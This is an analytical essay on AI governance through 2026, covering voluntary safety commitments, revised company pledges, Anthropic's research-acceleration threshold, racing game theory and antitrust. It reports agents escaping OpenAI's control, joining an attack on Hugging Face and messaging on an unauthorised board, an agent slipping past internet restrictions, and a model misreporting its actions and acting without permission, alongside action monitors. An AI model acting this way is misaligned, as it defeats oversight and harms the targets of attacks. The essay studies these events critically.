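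The usual reply is that only developers know what is feasible. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, told Gizmodo that he wanted to involve many kinds of people but to ground the process in the knowledge of developers, "who really understand what systems are being developed". This is a serious point, because a citizens' panel might reasonably demand proof that a model can never help anyone make a weapon. An engineer would have to explain that nobody could follow such a rule, since tests can find dangerous behaviour but can't prove its absence.

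But companies are not always reliable judges of what they can do. Nemitz and Oueslati recall that Google first claimed it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Developers also have a financial reason to call an expensive safeguard impossible, and outsiders often lack the information to contradict them. Independent specialists, such as the thirteen who wrote the EU code, partly solve this problem because they understand the technology but do not sell it. However, they know less about unreleased models than the companies' staff do.

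The history of the Asilomar method gives the critics some support. In 1975 about 140 scientists met there to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering, and an American funding agency made the rules a condition of its grants the following year. A follow-up meeting in 2000, which many of the original organisers attended, concluded that the model no longer suited the field, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that the 2017 conference repeated the old mistake by being invitation-only and strengthened industry's control over AI governance. Their point about the invitation-only meeting is stronger than their point about industry control, because several of the 23 principles, such as the one requiring "strict safety and control measures" for self-improving AI, would be quite inconvenient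 for industry if enforced.

Tasioulas, Landemore and Shadbolt suggest that experts, including those at large companies, should supply knowledge but not choose or rank the values. In practice, supplying knowledge is hard to separate from choosing values. For example, the answer to the seemingly technical question of whether discrimination is "specific" to a model's advanced capabilities determined whose injuries developers had to look for.

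### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its own answers. The company's staff had written the existing one. In 2023, as an experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative of the country, to draft another.

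The researchers used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements and can add their own. Participants don't reply to each other, so they have little opportunity to argue. The software groups people who vote alike, which lets organisers find statements that appeal to groups that otherwise disagree. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 or 38 votes per person, depending on how many registered voters one counts. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support and reworded them for training.

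About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. This suggests that, at least for a small chatbot, rules written by amateurs need not make a model worse.

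Anthropic kept a lot of control, however. It and its partner chose the question, removed some statements and did the final editing, and Anthropic had not promised to use the result. It later added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants were also deciding how a chatbot should behave, and a company can share that decision much more easily than the decision whether to build a stronger model.

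Taiwan has gone further on both counts. In 2015 its government used the same kind of online consultation to decide how to regulate Uber, and put recommendations from the public and the taxi unions into policy. City AM reports that Taiwanese participants in more recent exercises on AI have voted on whether governments should slow its development.

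## Have developers done what they promised?

AI companies have mostly kept their promises to publish documents but have often weakened their promises to hold back a model. The evidence is uneven because outsiders usually have to rely on what the companies disclose.

### The White House commitments

The most systematic check of the eight White House commitments of 2023 is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and her colleagues. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

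The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 scored zero. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9%, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three criteria.) A company that scored zero may still have good security but not disclose it, since a detailed description would help a thief. But each criterion was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

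Other scores overstate what the companies did. The average for watermarking and similar labels was 92%, largely because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never defined what protecting children required.

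The scores therefore measure disclosure more than conduct, but they are still useful for promises whose purpose is openness. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let an American testing institute examine their models. Eight companies scored zero for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, which is odd because rewards for reporting only work if people know about them.

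### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The main promise made at Seoul is easier to check: developers were to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit opened. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days around the deadline. xAI published a draft in time and promised a revised version within three months, but took six months to produce it.

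Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments, and eight of them still had no framework in November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight include all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. Compliance of 60% nine months after the deadline is poor for a promise that only required companies to write a framework. However, most of the eight are not among the companies with the strongest models.

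The frameworks that do exist vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for that work. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted all of its competitors' best practices would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal without developing new ones.

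The researchers who gave these low scores work for SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management. They took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of accidents to learn from. But Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them, which is a problem whatever standard is used.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, which is to have an outside reviewer check whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. A reviewer with access to internal records could answer many questions that can't be answered from public documents, but a company could still pass by writing a framework that is easy to follow.

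### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, to the public as an "experimental" version without a safety report. Twenty-two days later it published a six-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and risks. Critics complained that the card contained little about tests for dangerous capabilities.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI open letter that accused Google of breaking the Seoul Commitments. PauseAI is a campaign group. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model.

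The wording at Seoul makes it hard to say who was right. The companies promised to be open about the part outsiders play in assessing risks, but they set no date for reporting on a new model and may withhold sensitive commercial information. Google had a weaker case under its White House commitment, which called for reports on all significant new public releases. Calling the model "experimental" could help Google only if a model that large numbers of people are using does not count as released, which is hard to defend.

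The delay probably did little harm in itself. But a safety report is most useful before people start to rely on a model, and a company that can choose when to publish the report can keep its findings out of the model's first reviews.

### Grades and questionnaires

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies than any other regular assessment of developers' conduct. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points, where an A is worth 4). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed.

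Mistral came last of the nine companies, which does not fit the expectation that European law will produce the safest ones. The reviewers noted that it still had no safety framework, although it had promised one at Seoul. All nine did badly on "existential safety", meaning their plans for controlling much more capable AI. Six got an F, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary.

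The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter that called for a pause, and several of the experts have publicly warned of catastrophe. The panel members chose their own weights for the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot check how far they disagreed. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, because a harsh marker lowers every developer's grade. The evidence stops at 3 June, before the summer's disclosures about AI agents that hacked other organisations.

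In February 2025, the OECD opened a scheme for companies to report on their own practices under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, published that April. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also many firms that don't build frontier models. All participants answer the same questions about matters such as risk assessment, security and the labelling of AI-made content, so their answers are easier to compare than separately designed reports. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and a company can describe its testing procedure accurately without revealing that a particular model did badly.

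### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

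The table compares three of the most important revisions.

| Text | Old promise | New version | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Principles, 2018, revised 2025 | No weapons or other technology mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | "Appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with international law and human rights | Democracies should lead in AI, and companies should work with them on national security |
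| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023, revised 2026 | No training or release of models that could cause catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Anthropic's own plans, kept apart from stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Holding back alone would not make the world safer if competitors carried on |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023, revised 2025 | Release only of models whose risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower | Release of a "High" model if OpenAI judges its safeguards adequate; persuasion is no longer a tracked risk | Rules for users deal better with persuasion, and requirements must adapt to what rivals release |

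Google wrote its principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google ruled out using AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, though its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that this list of exclusions might change. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who would chair the Dumfries House talks 19 months later, and James Manyika, another Google executive, explained the change in a blog post.

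Google's 2018 weapons pledge was one of the most precise sentences in any company's principles, because an engineer could check a proposed contract against it and say no. The new version describes a procedure, which could allow a missile guidance system if people supervised it and its use was lawful. There is a respectable argument for allowing this, since democracies need weapons and somebody has to build them. But employees who joined Google because of the 2018 pledge no longer have the commitment it offered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also dropped earlier restrictions on military work between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

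OpenAI's revision partly changed its method. In 2023 it measured how much risk remained after safeguards, whereas the 2025 version starts from the model's capabilities, though both approaches can lead to the same decision. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework. This was more than a change of method, because a rule against using ChatGPT for political campaigns restrains customers but not OpenAI. By mid-2026 OpenAI had updated the framework again, and the index's reviewers still wanted it to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisory group.

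Anthropic's revision got the most attention because the company had based much of its reputation on the old promise. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to withholding a potentially unsafe model if another developer has already released a similar one. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks that such specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

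In a review of its old policy, Anthropic said the policy had led it to build stronger safeguards, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and influenced laws in California and New York. But the policy had not produced agreement on how dangerous any given model was, and governments had acted slowly. If Anthropic had expected other developers to stop at the same point, its reason for stopping there alone was weaker than in 2023, because they clearly would not.

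thezvi accepts that the company was right to announce the change openly but insists that it broke promises on which people had relied, and so made future agreements between laboratories harder. That seems fair. The purpose of a promise to stop is to hold when stopping is expensive, and competition was the most predictable expense of all. A company that drops the promise for that reason gives its rivals grounds to doubt the next one.

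In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and keeps a "roadmap" of safety goals. thezvi calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

The first results are mixed. In its roadmap in February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for them in return for rewards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had set a deadline and a standard of comparison beforehand, and most safety promises don't include both.

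Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not been running on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse covered 133 million chats. Contractors are less likely than strangers to be building weapons, so the danger may have been small. Still, Anthropic failed to keep a promise for eleven months, and the public learned of this only because the company disclosed it. thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, changed position in *Anthropic Risk Report* after reading how much Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily.

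### Anthropic's research threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, for AI that speeds up the company's own research. In September, Amodei had cited this kind of acceleration as a reason to slow down.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it is not close to having. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve. If a capability index normally rises by 15 points a year, it would have to rise by 30, AI would plausibly have to account for a substantial part of the difference, and the trend would have to look likely to accelerate further. This is stricter than doubling researchers' productivity,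 because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Anthropic's position changed quickly, partly in documents for investors, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | Signs of acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Prospectus | A warning that Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
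| 2 November | First amendment | An admission that this had already happened once, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | Two reports by METR | An estimate that the pace had about doubled, and criticism of the August report |
| 9 November | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | A judgement, which Anthropic called uncertain, that this model did not meet the threshold |
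| 10 November | Second amendment | A determination that Anthropic had met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible. The safety report covers one model, whereas Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It seems odd that the company put such an important safety finding in a securities filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can face legal liability for misleading investors, so its lawyers had a reason to be frank that does not apply to a voluntary report.

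METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, had read the unredacted version of the August risk report. It calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the acceleration was 1.97 times. "Less than a factor of 2" was true, but few readers would have guessed how close to 2 the figure was. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, the end of the period the report covered.

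This is not a finding that Anthropic concealed a breach. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Some disagreed about whether it had done so by the autumn. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report in May, finding that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

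METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for its second November report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data included three internal models better than any the public had seen. Released models alone would have shown a smaller change.

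According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the true figure was between 1.3 and 3, allowing for other uncertainties, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees thought AI made them up to 12 times as productive, because they answered quickly and an individual's speed is not the same as the company's.

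At 1.3 Anthropic would be well short of the threshold and at 3 far past it, so the observed data alone could not show whether it had crossed. METR said its estimate might be too high because the index uses tasks that are easy to mark, and progress on messier work may be slower, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR takes no payment for its work, although the companies give it access to their models and credits to run them.

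Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was measuring. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply.

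His argument is reasonable for a list of research methods but less convincing for forecasts of how good future models will be, some of which Anthropic also withheld. The company based its determination on expectations like these, and it has not disclosed how much acceleration it expects, or when. The words "or expect" in the policy sensibly let a company act before the damage is done, but they also leave the timing almost entirely to its own judgement, so a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have made a more modest forecast.

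Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything. By that point it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be recording all critical AI development, which it calls "eyes on everything". Some of the monitoring already exists. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and a monitor checked each action before the agent could carry it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to people.

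These figures come from Anthropic, and a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor allows too much. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications" and said it would publish further reports. It has not yet published a list of which planned measures were ready in time, which would be the simplest way to check whether it kept this promise.

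### Does reading a code change an engineer's choices?

These cases all concern companies, but principles might also work through individuals. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this experimentally in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional body for computer scientists, and its code is meant to be a basis for ethical decisions.

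The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions in 11 situations, or answered that they were unsure. The situations included deciding how much data to collect about users and whether to take a company's code home.

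The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the 11 situations. One was based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly whenever it detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment is good evidence that showing people a code once does not have a large effect, but weaker evidence that codes have no effect, because the groups were small. In one situation about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose one particular option, compared with 50% of those who had not, and even that gap was not statistically significant after correction for 11 tests. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the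 code added to a general reminder. Participants also said what they would do in an imaginary job, where nobody could fire them for refusing.

Earlier experiments mostly involved business students and managers. Several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect.

The researchers also asked students about news stories. None of the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 would. This doesn't prove that the story changed their minds, because the students who knew it may already have been more interested in ethics. But it suggests that a developer might learn more from a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack than from another list of principles.

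None of this directly tests Seger's idea that principles slowly change a profession's culture. Such a test would require years of exposure to the principles, not the few minutes a questionnaire takes. It would also need a comparison group of engineers who had never heard of the principles, and there are probably few of them left in AI.

### Why compliance does not prove that the promise worked

Wang and her colleagues found that all 16 companies met the criterion of publishing what their models can do, and attribute this to market forces. A company that promised to publish this information might have done so anyway to advertise its models, so it deserves little credit for keeping its word.

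Companies also choose which promises to make. The average score was 69% for companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and 45% for those that signed in September. Two extra months can hardly explain the 24-point gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. The researchers think it more likely that the first group's normal practices already matched the commitments better. If so, the high scores partly reflect which companies were willing to sign.

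Five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, updated their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. Improvements to a framework in 2026 may therefore be due more to a statute than to the commitments made in Seoul, even if the statute took the idea of such frameworks from earlier promises.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its promise, but timing gives some evidence of the promise's effect. Several companies that had lacked a safety framework for years published one within days of the Seoul deadline. The promise very probably caused them to publish when they did, since it is hard to think of another reason for so many to do so that week. It is much less clear that it made any model safer. Wang and her colleagues suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making a commitment,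 partly to show what they changed because of it. That would help, although a company has every reason to credit its promises with things it would have done anyway.

Broken promises are just as hard to interpret. A company that keeps half of its commitments may be doing more than it would have done if it had made none. When Google and Anthropic revised their commitments, they had no need to delete promises that didn't affect them, so they presumably expected the old wording to restrict them, or at least embarrass them.

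Companies also sometimes show restraint they never promised. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Nine months earlier, it had given up its commitment to hold back unsafe models whatever its competitors did.

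## Why would a company keep a principle that nobody enforces?

AI companies have kept some unenforced promises at real expense and dropped others because competitors did not do the same. Both choices can be rational, depending on what a company stands to gain by breaking its promise and what it expects its rivals to do.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model that they cannot yet make safe. Both have endorsed prudence at the frontier. Each must either hold its model back or ship it, without knowing what the other will do. Each number is what an outcome is worth to one company, counting profit, reputation and risk together.

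| | B holds back | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A ships** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by shipping and 6 by holding back. If B ships, A gets 3 by shipping and 1 by holding back. Shipping is better for A by 2 whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both ship and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The principle of prudence makes no difference, because A would do better by shipping even if it were certain that B would keep its word.

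A penalty can change this. Shipping always gains a company exactly 2, so a company that expects to be penalized by more than 2 will hold back regardless of what its rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if a regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine has to be above 20.

Now suppose a company that ships alone gets only 5, because it bears more of the risk. Its model might attack the company's own systems, for example, and no other company would share the blame. If B holds back, A now gets 6 by holding back and 5 by shipping. If B ships, A still gets 1 by holding back and 3 by shipping. Each company does best by copying the other, and game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt.

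Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will hold back. Then:

- holding back is worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p*
- shipping is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p*

Holding back is better when 3*p* is more than 2, which means *p* must be above two thirds. An unenforced principle can work here without making anybody more virtuous, because it only has to raise each company's confidence that the other will hold back from, say, 60% to 70%. Small penalties also help. An expected loss of 1 from shipping would lower the necessary probability to one third, whereas it would have no effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

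*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races to build stronger AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that such races are prisoner's dilemmas. It argues that racing is not in a party's own interest because it increases the risks, makes the opponent more likely to race, and may bring smaller gains than people expect.

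Both companies have to see it that way. If B thinks shipping alone is worth 8, it will ship, and A will expect this and ship too. Extra competitors also make holding back less likely. If A has four rivals and each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do so is about 66%, which is just too low for A to hold back as well.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help companies cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in the game. They are trust (*p*), large gains when everyone holds back (the 6), small losses for a company that holds back alone (the 1), small gains for one that ships alone (the 8 or 5), and large losses when everyone ships (the 3). Companies can therefore encourage cooperation by changing the payoffs as well as by building trust. For example, if they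 raised the 1 to 2 by sharing safety tools with anyone who held back, the necessary probability would fall from two thirds to a half.

### When the game repeats

Developers release models every few months, so they can punish each other in later rounds. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma B holds back until A ships, then ships in every later round. By shipping, A gains 2 once but loses 3 in every later round, so holding back is worthwhile if A values each round more than 40% as highly as the one before. The threat of a race deters A only if B can see what A has done and enough rounds remain. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round.

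Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this with two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the best model is ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. They find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, either can last, and which one does depends partly on what each company expects the other to do.

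This middle range runs from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α. Here α is how strongly a company's profit grows with its own capability, β is how strongly its rival's capability reduces that profit, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is a half, expectations matter when the risk is between 0.5 and 1 on the model's scale. Real companies don't know where they are on that scale, and they disagree about it.

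Secrecy makes pacing harder, because the longer a company can hide an internal model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Embedded evaluators could therefore reassure competitors that a company is keeping its promise, as well as finding faults.

A company that is behind may be the hardest to restrain. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among players who fall behind. In its game, two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 68, reduced by the chance of losing everything. Both would therefore do better by developing safely if that chance exceeded about 13%, even though the unsafe choice earns more points in every round.

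### Staff, customers, investors and insurers

Without a regulator, the penalties for breaking a principle have to come from people the company depends on. Its staff can probably apply the most pressure, because good researchers are scarce and often see a problem first. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to continue without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

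Staff cannot remove the competition between laboratories, though. Hindustan Times' *Violates antitrust laws* reports that in July senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

Customers have less influence because they can rarely judge how safe a model is. Altman described the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. That reasoning works for an agent that misleads its user, but a model that would help a stranger make a pathogen may still serve every other customer well. The clearest action customers took in 2026 was a lawsuit against slowing down.

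Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, while another found them credible, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Staying private at least postpones pressure from public shareholders.

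Insurers could in theory charge careless developers more, as they do with careless shipowners, but Askell and colleagues note that the worst AI accidents might cost more than any insurer could pay. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A company without insurance has a reason to be careful, but an insurer that has withdrawn can't demand an inspection. No insurer is publicly known to have made a frontier developer delay a model.

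A false public statement can also be expensive. The US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle the case. The sum is small for a frontier developer, and the case concerned a claim about a product's abilities, not a safety principle. The same law would be much harder to use against a company that had praised prudence than against one that had made a specific promise. The threat of liability therefore gives lawyers a reason to keep principles vague, which makes them less useful to everyone else.

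### Competition law

If each company would hold back provided the others did, they could agree to do so together, but in the United States such a pacing agreement could be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a pacing agreement can look like a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

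Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement six days earlier, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the other companies' leaders supported him. The subscribers argue that a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable. They told the court that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

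There is precedent for that argument. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers said low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court rejected the claim that competition itself was the danger. The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Public support for an essay seems fairly weak evidence of one, particularly as the essay did not settle how much anybody would slow down. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

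Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. This is a problem for using principles to build trust, because a public promise works by convincing rivals that a company will hold back. The more convincing the promise is, the more it may look like part of an agreement with them.

Companies also lack official guidance on collaborating with competitors. American agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Existing law protects joint research only partially, in Holland & Knight's view.

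Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. There is some reason for suspicion, because a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors can release their models. But sharing a test for dangerous capabilities is very different from agreeing on a release date. An exemption could cover shared tests and leave any delay to the government, since companies that obey a legal waiting period are not conspiring.

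The distinction may soon matter in practice. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

### What made OpenAI stop in 2026?

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, first after the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had escaped, hundreds of them joined the attack, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one by one.

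On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It therefore paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both the attack and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Smaller training runs and work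 on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The second pause began with a much smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

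Incidents started both pauses. OpenAI stopped the first research runs before it announced anything about Astra's rating. It told reporters that the August measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the company's stronger safeguards from that incident.

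Written rules seem to have affected how far the pauses went. The "Critical" threshold gave OpenAI a reason to restrict Astra before the model had attacked anyone. In September, the company had a safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Without that written assumption, a conversation with a chatbot might have looked like a minor fault to fix while training continued, but the assumption made it hard to deny that the argument had failed. Both documents were far more precise than a call for prudence.

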